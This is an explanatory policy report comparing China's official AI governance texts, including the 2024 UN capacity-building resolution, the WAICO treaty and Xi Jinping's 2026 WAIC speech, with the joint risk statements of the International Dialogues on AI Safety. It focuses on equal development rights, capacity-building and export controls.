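# Development, capacity-building and opposition to containment in China's official AI texts

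## Which texts are being compared, and who writes them?

Since October 2023 the Chinese government has issued, sponsored or hosted a series of texts on how countries should govern artificial intelligence. Three themes recur. Chinese officials hold that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop AI. They promise to help developing countries with capacity-building, meaning the training, computing power, data, models, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to develop, use and govern AI. And they oppose technology monopolies, exclusive blocs and export controls, which are laws that forbid the sale of listed technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. Over the same years leading Chinese AI researchers have signed joint statements with foreign colleagues on the dangers of advanced AI. Those statements contain little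 about equal rights or capacity-building and almost nothing about export controls.

On 17 July 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference (WAIC), the annual Shanghai event at which China announces much of its international AI policy. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he urged countries to help the Global South with capacity-building and to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". He offered developing countries 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes over five years.

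Three months earlier, senior AI scientists from China and abroad met at the Royal Society in London and signed a statement, which appears in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They warned that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. They asked governments to require tests of the most advanced models before release and to help keep the most dangerous capabilities away from malicious users. The statement does not mention the Global South or export controls.

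Chinese officials do discuss the scientists' subject, though the scientists hardly mention the officials' concerns. Xi also told his audience that AI must stay under human control, and he spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control", the situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

### The official texts

The official texts are documents and speeches from Chinese state or Party bodies, and documents from meetings China hosted or led. Nine of them matter most.

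| Date | Text | Issuer | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government | None: a proposal to other governments |
| July 2024 | Resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building | UN General Assembly, at China's initiative | A recommendation to member states |
| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance | WAIC | None |
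| September 2024 | AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All | Chinese government | None: a political commitment by China |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | WAIC | None |
| June 2026 | White paper on global governance | State Council Information Office | None: a statement of Chinese policy |
| 16 July 2026 | Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 states at the first signing | A treaty |
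| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech at WAIC | Xi Jinping | None: political pledges |
| July 2026 | WAIC chair's statement | The conference chair | None |

Only the WAICO agreement creates law between states. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal at WAIC in July 2025, and Xi presented it to other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that November, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the founding members agreed to set up an independent intergovernmental organization with its seat in Shanghai to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The founding members included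 Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Cuba and Serbia.

More governments, including Brunei, Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) reported. A treaty of this kind usually binds a state only after the state has ratified it and the treaty has entered into force. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson put the number of founding members at 38 and described China as the first to ratify, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The spokesperson also spoke of moving the organization into actual operation, so WAICO in late 2026 still exists mainly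 as a treaty.

The other texts differ in who had to agree to them, which affects how much readers can conclude from each. The 2023 initiative, the 2024 action plan, the white paper and Xi's speech are the Chinese state's own texts. No foreign government had to approve them, so they are the best guide to the message Beijing wants others to hear.

Other governments reviewed the UN resolution before it passed. The sponsor of a General Assembly resolution circulates a draft, which diplomats send home, and their ministries respond with objections and amendments. Xi noted that the resolution passed by consensus, which in UN practice means that no delegation asked for a vote. Wording adopted this way has to be acceptable to rival governments, and it tends to be general. The same applies to APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), which China obtained a week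 after Xi's speech, when it hosted an APEC forum on AI in Chengdu. The statement was issued jointly by APEC's member economies, which include the United States.

The WAIC documents are harder to attribute. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) repeatedly uses phrases such as "we agree" and "we resolve", but has no list of signatories identifying "we". The conference published the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), also without any government's signature. In 2026 the hosts chose a chair's statement, in which the chair sums up a meeting without asking every delegation to approve each line. Representatives of more than 100 countries and international organizations attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), but attending did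 not commit them to the statement. These documents are good evidence of the position China wanted the conference to take, but only weak evidence that the other governments there share it.

Chinese officials present the series as one continuous policy. In his speech, Xi described a progression from the 2023 initiative through the UN resolution and the capacity-building plan to WAICO. In Shanghai, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, similarly called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

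### The scientists' statements

The scientists' statements are joint public statements on AI risk that researchers sign in a personal capacity. The main series comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in 2023. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Russell is at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

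The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, runs the series. The forum began as a project of the American research organization FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, as FAR.AI describes in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. According to IDAIS, it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

| Meeting | Date and place | Conveners or hosts | Signatories (approximate) | Who received the statement |
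|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023, Ditchley Park | Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang | 19 | Governments, ahead of Britain's AI Safety Summit |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum | 24 | Senior Chinese officials and company heads |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | 31 | Policymakers who joined the meeting |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32 | Senior Chinese officials and technology executives |
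| London | 17–19 April 2026, Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang and others | States, with the US and China singled out |

None of the five statements has legal force. A signature commits the person who gives it, not the university or company beside the name.

The method has changed little. Participants spend a day or more discussing technical and policy questions, turn their points of agreement into a short text, and sign it before they leave or soon after. In Beijing, they ended the first day with a set of proposed red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should be allowed to have or show. On the second day, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who by the organizers' account "expressed enthusiasm". In London, participants drafted and signed their text over three days, according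 to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Because each text is published as a consensus, it includes only what people from Beijing, Berkeley and Montreal will all sign, which favours subjects on which they already agree.

The texts also differ in scope. The 2026 chair's statement has fifteen points, on subjects as varied as electricity supply, workers' rights and the diversity of civilizations, while the London statement covers only cyberattacks and biological misuse. Omitting a subject from the London statement is therefore weaker evidence of a lack of concern than omitting it from the chair's statement would be.

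Not all the signatories are strictly scientists. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, as a signatory in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Shanghai signatories also included two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, as well as an employee of the American AI company Anthropic and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun. People from Chinese institutions and companies made up 4 of the 19 signatories at the first meeting, in Oxford, but 13 of 24 in Beijing and about half in Shanghai, including Fu both times.

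Diplomats call this sort of exchange Track II diplomacy. Experts, often joined by retired officials, meet unofficially and can test ideas that their governments are not ready to discuss. Track I is official negotiation, in which people speak under instructions. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, which brought Western and Soviet scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. The comparison comes from a friendly source, since the magazine's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice, but it describes the ambition well.

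Chinese researchers also contributed, as individuals, to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a forum similar to IDAIS. It is a much longer document and covers what safety researchers should study.

The Shanghai dialogue ended on 25 July 2025, and WAIC published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in the same city the next day. The scientists had presented their own statement to senior Chinese officials after their discussions, so a lack of contact between scientists and officials is unlikely to explain the difference between the texts.

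### Computing power, open weights and the Global South

The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. China counts itself among them, although it is one of the two leading AI powers. Its officials use the term alongside "AI divide", which means the unequal ability of countries, and of groups within them, to build, use and benefit from AI.

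Much of that gap is due to computing power, the specialized chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Wang and Jiang, two research assistants at the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai, write that a few countries and leading companies hold the advantage in computing power, data, models and technical standards, while many developing countries lack infrastructure and face high costs. Computing power connects two of the Chinese themes, because a poor country needs chips to build its own AI, and advanced chips are the main thing that American export controls keep from China.

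Open-weight models can partly make up for the shortage. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A ministry or start-up with modest hardware can then adapt the model instead of training one from scratch. In the 2026 chair's statement, the Chinese hosts called open source and openness "vital pathways" to inclusive AI development. The London signatories pointed out that releasing a frontier open-weight model is irreversible, because the developer cannot take back the parameters once people have copied them.

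Three explanations are possible for the difference between the official texts and the scientists' statements. The Chinese state and its scientists may divide the work, with the state handling development and trade, the scientists handling technical risk, and neither addressing the other's subject. The difference may come from the audience, since officials are addressing developing countries whose support China wants, while the scientists are addressing the governments and companies closest to the most capable systems. Or their priorities may differ, with the scientists more worried about catastrophe and the officials more worried about being held back.

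## What does an equal right to develop AI mean in Chinese official texts?

In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), the Chinese government proposed that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". Chinese officials have restated this claim many times since, sometimes in different terms. By October 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson was asserting a broader right of every country to possess the basic capabilities for developing AI on its own. In the main texts, officials have not named any government that must provide those capabilities to a country that lacks them.

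### Where the claim comes from

The claim to an equal right to develop AI adapts an older one, the right to development. According to the legal scholar Subedi in *Declaration on the Right to Development*, the Senegalese jurist Kéba M'baye first proposed that right in 1972. African states wrote it into their human rights charter in 1981. In 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on it by 146 votes to 1. The United States voted against, and eight countries abstained, including Britain, Japan and West Germany.

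The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) says the right belongs to "every human person and all peoples". It mainly assigns duties to states, which have the primary responsibility for creating favourable conditions at home and internationally and must cooperate to remove obstacles to development. It gives states one explicit right of their own, to make national development policies, and ties that right to a duty to improve the well-being of the whole population. The nearest passage to China's later sentence about AI is in the preamble, which calls equality of opportunity for development a prerogative of nations as well as of individuals.

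The declaration is not legally binding. Subedi adds that it does not clearly specify what obligations follow from the right, and that governments in both rich and poor countries still disagree about its status. The equal right to develop AI has the same weakness.

China presents itself as both a claimant and a champion of the right to development. According to the State Council Information Office's June 2026 white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, China played a "constructive role" in formulating the 1986 declaration. The government had already published a white paper on the right in 2016. In its conclusion, as carried in China Daily's *China issues white paper on right to development* (2016), the government called China the "world's largest developing country" and promised that it would always defend humanity's right to development.

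Xi Jinping advanced this idea at the UN in September 2021 by announcing the Global Development Initiative, China's general programme for speeding up progress towards the UN's development goals. In the initiative's concept paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) called development the "master key to all problems" and a prerequisite for protecting human rights. In 1986, by contrast, the General Assembly had asked for equal attention to civil, political, economic, social and cultural rights, and declared that promoting some of them could not justify denying others. Like the concept paper, the Chinese government's AI texts put development first.

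### How the wording changed

In its 2023 initiative, the Chinese government stated the equal right in a paragraph about how countries should treat one another. It extended the right to countries of any "social system", so a one-party state has the same right as a liberal democracy. It then called for open-source AI and opposed groups that obstruct other countries' development. Near the end, it called for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" in AI development and governance, and for assistance to developing countries. The initiative already outlines most of the later versions.

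In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. They declared that every country, rich or poor, has a right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI". The wording no longer included "equal" or the reference to social systems. The leaders also paired the right to development with digital sovereignty, under which they listed each country's right to write its own regulations, build research capacity and pursue technological autonomy.

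Brazil, which hosted the summit, also used this wording. Its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the summit that AI must not be "a privilege for the few", D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*.

China hosted the next meeting, held by the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a Eurasian political and security group, in Tianjin on 1 September 2025. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, the member states emphasized in their main declaration that all countries "enjoy the equal right to develop and use AI". They presented this as in line with the UN's 2024 capacity-building resolution, although the resolution's own phrase is "equal opportunities". In a separate statement on AI issued the same day, SCO leaders promised cooperation on infrastructure, training and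 investment, much of it voluntary, but did not include the sentence about an equal right. India, an SCO member, is not among the nine states listed at the head of that statement.

The June 2026 white paper uses a broader and vaguer formula, saying that AI governance should proceed in a spirit of "openness, shared outcomes, and equal rights". Here equal rights describe how countries should govern AI, and the white paper does not repeat the sentence about developing it. The formula is based on sovereign equality, the principle that every state has the same standing to take part in global governance and benefit from it.

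In his Shanghai speech the following month, Xi spoke of aid and fairness but did not mention an equal right, probably because he had new programmes to announce. The foreign ministry was speaking of rights again within a week.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that countries should respect one another's digital sovereignty in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which China submitted to a UN meeting on cybersecurity. The ministry described this as each country's right to choose its own path in developing AI and its own "AI technologies, products, and services". It also said that no country should have to take sides.

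In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Releasing the Position Paper* (2026), spokesperson Lin Jian described digital sovereignty as another important principle "after cyber sovereignty", China's older claim that each state may govern the internet within its own borders. Digital sovereignty was less new than Lin implied, because the BRICS leaders had used the term a year earlier. The new element was the right to choose products and services, which protects a country as a buyer as well as a developer. This right would be most useful to a government that wants Chinese equipment and expects American pressure not to buy it.

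The largest change came on 26 October 2026, when another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about China's progress report on capacity-building. According to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), Guo said every country has a right to possess the "foundational capabilities for independent AI development" and the freedom to choose a path that fits its own conditions. Other governments can honour a right to develop AI by not interfering, but non-interference would not give these capabilities to a country with no chips and few engineers. Guo did not define the capabilities, and a single answer at a press briefing is weak evidence of a settled change in policy.

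### Four readings of the right

The Chinese wording of an equal right to develop AI can be read to mean that others need only not interfere, or that they must provide something. Who has a duty depends on the reading.

On the narrowest reading, any state may build AI and no other state may stop it. The 2023 initiative supports this reading most directly, because the government followed the sentence on equal rights by opposing "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". Every government, including China's, would have a duty not to interfere, but this duty matters most for states that control scarce technology, above all the United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips. The duty costs no money, but a government that accepts it gives up a means of pressure.

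Fair access to markets and technology would require more. Supplier countries would have to keep trade open and treat buyers alike, and their companies would have to sell on that basis. The BRICS leaders called for easier access to AI technology and "critical components", and they did not want technical standards to become barriers for developing economies, but they also wanted protection for intellectual property. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for a "non-discriminatory development environment" in its July 2026 position paper. Neither text contains a promise about price.

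Under this reading, China would also have duties as a supplier. Citing media reports, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that China might soon limit access to its open-source models. If Beijing imposed such limits on security grounds, it would have to explain how they differ from the foreign restrictions it opposes.

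A claim to assistance would require richer countries to supply money, training or computing power. The idea goes back to the 1986 declaration, in which the UN General Assembly called international cooperation essential to giving developing countries "appropriate means and facilities". Chinese officials often call for such help but rarely present it as something a particular country owes. The 2023 initiative states only that "efforts should be made" to assist developing countries. Guo's remark comes closest to claiming a right to assistance, but Guo did not say who would owe it.

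In the June 2026 white paper, China's State Council Information Office urged developed countries to meet their obligations on development assistance, and developing countries to cooperate with one another. China counts itself among the developing countries, and Xi accordingly described its contributions on AI as "international public goods" that a responsible major country offers. On this account, China contributes voluntarily, while Western countries are obliged to pay for development assistance.

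The fourth reading is sovereignty over how a country governs AI at home. Foreign companies would have to obey local law, and foreign governments could not impose their own rules. The evidence for this reading is strong and consistent. The 2023 initiative requires suppliers of AI products to respect other countries' sovereignty and laws, the BRICS leaders affirmed each country's right to its own regulatory framework, and the SCO leaders based their cooperation on "respecting national sovereignty". According to Lingua Sinica's *AI Governance Agreement*, the Communist Party typically uses that last phrase to signal rules centred on the state over rules that emphasize citizens and other stakeholders. This sovereignty still allows for common rules, as the July position paper calls for global standards for testing the risks of large AI models.

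Freedom from interference and domestic sovereignty therefore have the firmest support across the series. Support for fair access has grown since 2025. Assistance is a constant theme of Chinese policy, but the case for treating it as a right depends heavily on one sentence from October 2026.

### A medical model for a country with no data centre

Suppose the health ministry of a low-income country wants an AI model that can answer nurses' questions in the national language. The country has no data centre. The ministry can start from an open-weight model, but adapting it requires computing power, medical text in the language, engineers, and doctors to check the answers. The ministry would get very different help under each of the four readings.

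| Reading | What the health ministry gains | Who has to act | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from interference | No foreign government may block the project | Other governments, by holding back | Computing power, data, staff and money |
| Fair access | It can rent computing power abroad on the same terms as other buyers | Supplier countries and their companies | Money to pay for it, local data and trained staff |
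| Assistance | Training, computing time or funds for collecting medical text | Donor governments and development banks | A way to insist if no donor comes forward |
| Domestic sovereignty | It sets the rules for patient data and decides whether clinics may use the model | Foreign suppliers, by obeying local law | Physical control of any records on foreign servers |

The two best-supported readings, freedom from interference and domestic sovereignty, are the least useful to this country. Freedom from interference changes little because foreign governments are unlikely to object to a model for nurses. Domestic sovereignty gives the ministry authority over the system, but the ministry cannot yet build it. If it rents computing power abroad, it may also struggle to enforce its own rules on patient data.

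The BRICS statement comes closest to the ministry's needs. The leaders called for multilingual datasets, local AI talent and "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models", which describes this project well. They also wanted to remove barriers to finance, but they committed no money in the statement and looked to "domestic measures", including multilateral development banks, to correct differences in infrastructure.

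The scope of the right depends largely on what Guo meant by foundational capabilities. If the phrase covers a national data centre, a country has a claim to something expensive that it may not need. If it means enough skill and computing power to adapt an existing model, a modest programme could satisfy the claim. Guo's emphasis on AI that can "address real problems" fits the second reading better.

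### Objections and replies

Critics object that China, itself an AI power, is an odd spokesman for countries without AI. In the DigiChina collection, the editor Johanna Costigan called Beijing's claim to belong to the developing world "increasingly strained" as its economic power grows. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argued that the popularity of Chinese open-source tools gives Beijing a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and described WAICO as a way to move the Global South onto that technology.

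In Chinese official texts, the right to develop AI belongs to all countries, strong or weak, so China's own strength does not count against its claim. The foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI is "not the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). The texts also present China as the largest developing country, but one that no longer asks for all the privileges of that status. In the white paper, China's State Council Information Office recalled China's announcement that it would ask for no new "special and differential treatment" in World Trade Organization talks, meaning the lighter obligations and longer deadlines that trade rules allow developing countries.

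The first part of the reply works for freedom from interference, fair access and domestic sovereignty, because none of these depends on a country being poor. It fails for assistance, which depends on distinguishing giver from receiver. The trade pledge is a real but limited concession. China gave up new privileges in trade talks but not the label, which keeps its AI aid voluntary. Schaefer's worry about dependence also remains. On paper, the right to choose one's products includes the right to refuse Chinese ones, but that choice means little to a country with only one affordable supplier.

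Another objection is that the right belongs to states, not people. The 1986 declaration made the human person the "central subject" of development, but in the Chinese AI texts the right nearly always belongs to a country. A citizen could not invoke it against a government that blocked a foreign model or kept AI tools for its own officials. A government could invoke it to reject outside criticism of how it uses AI on its own people.

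Defenders can point to the preamble of the 1986 declaration, which makes equal opportunity a prerogative of nations as well as individuals. Subedi also accepts that the declaration can be read as giving rights to states, so the idea of a right of nations has a respectable history. The AI texts also include protections for individuals. The 2023 initiative has passages on privacy and discrimination, and the BRICS leaders supported each country's right to benefit from AI "while upholding fundamental rights". But the 1986 declaration joined the right of states to make policy with a duty to the whole population, including its "active, free and meaningful participation", and the equal-right sentence about AI has no such condition.

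Taiwan is a test of how far "all countries" extends. Costigan noted that Taiwan is developing its own language model from government data, its ethnic minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to reduce dependence on Chinese models and training data. Costigan found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the effort. This is a plausible prediction about Beijing's attitude, not a report of anything it has done.

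Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and therefore not as a country with a right of its own. This position is consistent with the wording of the texts, but it makes the equal right to develop AI depend on Beijing's recognition of statehood, a condition that the 2023 phrase "regardless of their size, strength, or social system" does not mention. Taiwan would therefore have no equal right, although it has 23 million people, its own government and an advanced chip industry.

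## What did the 2024 UN capacity-building resolution establish?

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese-led text on AI capacity-building, without a vote. More than 140 of the Assembly's 193 members, including the United States, co-sponsored it. The resolution stated that countries with advanced AI should help those without it, but it did not require anyone to share technology. It set up no fund or institution and did not mention export controls.

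### The main clauses

The UN General Assembly resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) has a preamble and fifteen numbered paragraphs. In UN resolutions, the preamble sets out reasons and principles, and the numbered paragraphs contain the Assembly's decisions and requests. A principle that appears only in the preamble carries less weight.

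In the preamble, the Assembly limited the resolution to "the non-military domain" and added that it does not address the development or use of AI for military purposes. This kept autonomous weapons out of the talks. It also kept out a central argument for controlling chip exports, that chips sold for civilian research can end up being used by an army.

The preamble also contains the resolution's closest equivalent to China's claim of an equal right to develop AI. The Assembly emphasized that "Member States should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI, "while respecting intellectual property rights and promoting innovation". China's Global AI Governance Initiative, issued nine months earlier, had referred to equal rights. It is easier for a government to accuse someone of violating its rights than of denying it an opportunity. The intellectual property condition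 also protects the companies that own the most capable models.

The resolution mentions technology transfer twice, both times "on mutually agreed terms". Under this common UN formula, the owner of a technology and the party that wants it negotiate the price and conditions, and either can refuse a deal. The Assembly encouraged transfers without asking any government to make a company sell. A state whose laws forbid a sale does not contradict the clause, because the two sides have not agreed on terms.

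The fifth paragraph lists forms of help, including technical assistance, staff training, joint research laboratories, capacity-building centres and seminars. The Assembly addressed the list to developed countries and to "those developing countries in a position to do so". That wording suits China, which can give aid and still call itself a developing country. The Assembly also encouraged more financing, but it named no sum and pointed to "voluntary cooperative initiatives".

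In the sixth paragraph, the Assembly asked all countries and other participants for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, but it did not define discrimination. Carlos Correa, executive director of the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, quoted this clause and one on open-source software and open models in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* (2024). He called them crucial because open models can help developing countries use AI and build their own skills. The Assembly was more guarded about open models than Correa, noting their benefits "as well as the potential risks".

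One clause in the preamble comes close to anti-containment language. In it, the Assembly noted with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and with the UN Charter could hinder AI development and cooperation. China could read this as a criticism of unilateral sanctions, while the United States could accept it by maintaining that its own restrictions are lawful.

China got less than it wanted on the role of the UN. Its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told reporters that China had wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. In the resolution's twelfth paragraph, the Assembly instead supported the UN's "central and coordinating role in international development cooperation", which concerns aid and leaves open who should write the rules for AI.

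The resolution's only firm follow-up is a report that the Assembly asked the UN secretary-general to present at its eightieth session, which opened in September 2025. The report was to describe the particular difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity and recommend remedies. The secretary-general had to prepare it "within existing resources, processes and documents", so the request brought no new money.

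### What adoption without a vote commits a state to

Resolution 78/311 does not legally require governments to provide training or share technology, because the General Assembly can only make recommendations on AI. The wording reflects this, as five of the numbered paragraphs begin with "encourages" and six with "calls upon". The Assembly can bind member states only on a few internal matters, above all the UN budget.

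A government can let a resolution pass without a vote and still reject part of it. In July 2025, for example, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in Central Asia that Tajikistan had introduced. The United States dissociated itself from the paragraph reaffirming the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development plan with 17 goals, and declined to support the costs of a proposed AI centre in Dushanbe (UN meeting record, *General Assembly Adopts Resolutions on UN Cooperation with Parliaments*).

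Co-sponsorship is a stronger signal, because a government chooses to put its name on the text. But the commitment is only political, and a later administration can change course. At the same July 2025 meeting, the American representative announced that the United States would stop reaffirming the 2030 Agenda "as a matter of course". Resolution 78/311 reaffirms that agenda near the top and includes progress towards the agenda's goals among its aims, so the United States would probably have objected to parts of the resolution a year after co-sponsoring it.

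The resolution is still useful to governments. Diplomats like to reuse language that everyone has already accepted, and a developing country can quote the text to a donor. Governments can also stretch its meaning, as the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization did in 2025 when they cited it in support of an equal right.

### From 28 sponsors to more than 140

China held four rounds of consultations with member states, along with bilateral talks, according to Xinhua's report in China Daily, *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). Fu said China had "actively taken on board the reasonable views and suggestions" of other members. Xinhua did not identify any clause that China changed or dropped.

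The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), a draft dated 25 June, has the same wording as the text adopted six days later, so any bargaining over the wording had ended before China formally submitted it. The draft then had 28 sponsors, including Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Qatar, none of them Western. Of the 28, only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia had also been among the 55 original sponsors of an American resolution on AI in March. More than 110 other governments joined as sponsors of China's text in under a week.

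The differences between the resolution and China's 2023 initiative suggest what broad support required. Besides changing rights to opportunities, the resolution omits the initiative's reference to social systems and its sentence opposing exclusive groups. Other governments may have insisted on these changes, or China may have left the contentious passages out of its first draft because it expected objections. In either case, Xinhua exaggerated when it wrote that the resolution "fully embodies" the initiative's core principles.

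The United States had at least two reasons to sign. China had co-sponsored the American resolution in March, so Washington had a favour to return, and Fu publicly thanked the United States for its "positive role". Almost all of the requests in the Chinese resolution were also already in the American one.

### How it compares with the American resolution

The Assembly adopted the American text on 21 March 2024, also without a vote. It was the first General Assembly resolution devoted to AI, and 123 countries co-sponsored it. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), resolves in its first numbered paragraph to bridge "artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". The first numbered paragraph of China's text makes the same pledge. The two texts also share much of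 their definition of trustworthy AI, the wording on technology transfer and a passage on training language models in many languages.

| Subject | American-led resolution, March 2024 | Chinese-led resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Non-military AI | Non-military AI |
| Equality | "Inclusive and equitable access" to benefits | "Equal opportunities" for member states |
| Technology transfer | On mutually agreed terms | On mutually agreed terms |
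| Computing power | Help for developing countries to "harness data and compute resources" | Wider access to infrastructure, with no mention of computing power |
| Testing and incidents | Testing before deployment, and ways for outsiders to report incidents | No provision |
| Human rights | States should stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | States must respect human rights |
| Role of the UN | Building consensus on safe AI | A central role in development cooperation |

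The phrase about a non-discriminatory business environment also came from the American text, where it described an aim of collaboration among companies, governments, universities and others, in a paragraph that began with the private sector. China put it in a separate paragraph addressed to the whole international community, which makes it easier to quote against a government that restricts trade or investment.

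The two resolutions are more similar on capacity-building than their titles suggest. South Centre (2024) highlighted the American resolution's passages on the urgent need to give developing countries technical and financial help. Only the American resolution mentions computing power.

The two texts differ much more on safety. The American text lists seventeen measures for governments to encourage, covering testing, incident reporting, risk monitoring, physical security, labels on AI-generated content and human oversight of automated decisions. China's text calls for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", for states to weigh the risks of open-source AI, and for steps against algorithmic bias. It contains no procedure for finding out whether a system is safe. Correa wrote that resolution 78/311 calls for robust frameworks against misuse such as cyberattacks, but the resolution has no such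 clause.

Smaller edits follow the same pattern. The American text states that badly designed or malicious AI systems "pose risks" and gives a long list, including discrimination, accidents and threats from malicious actors. The Chinese text states that they "could pose potential risks and challenges" and gives no list. The Chinese definition of trustworthy AI also omits "privacy preserving" and "responsible", which the American one includes.

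These omissions do not show that China rejected the safety measures. It had co-sponsored the American resolution that contains them, and it had the Assembly reaffirm that resolution in 78/311. Fu described the two resolutions as complementary, with the American one "more general" and the Chinese one about capacity-building. If China expected both to stand, it had little need to repeat the measures. Still, it chose development as the subject of its own resolution.

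The speeches at the two meetings differed similarly in emphasis. In March, according to the United Nations, the American representative spoke of the many existential challenges posed by AI. In July, according to the United Nations' *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, China's representative said that China's resolution stressed that poverty is the greatest global challenge. Neither resolution mentions biological weapons or a loss of human control, which are among the dangers that most concern the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and neither sets any red line.

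### Fu Cong's objection and the limits of the consensus

Fu attacked American policy on the day the resolution was adopted. On 21 June, the US Treasury Department had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. "We are firmly opposed to these sanctions," Fu told reporters, according to ABC News, and he called on Washington to lift them. He argued that the rule would divide the world's technical standards and AI rules, and that American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment. He also warned that a "fragmented approach" to AI would benefit nobody, Razdan reports in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times put a call for Washington to reverse its investment restrictions directly under the headline of *UN adopts Chinese resolution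 on closing AI gap* (2024).

China could not have put this objection into the resolution and kept the United States as a sponsor, because American diplomats would have been endorsing criticism of a rule their government had proposed ten days earlier. At the very least they would have asked for a vote, and close allies would probably have joined them in opposing the text. The general wording avoided this problem because China could apply "non-discriminatory business environment" to the Treasury rule and the United States could apply it to China's treatment of foreign technology companies.

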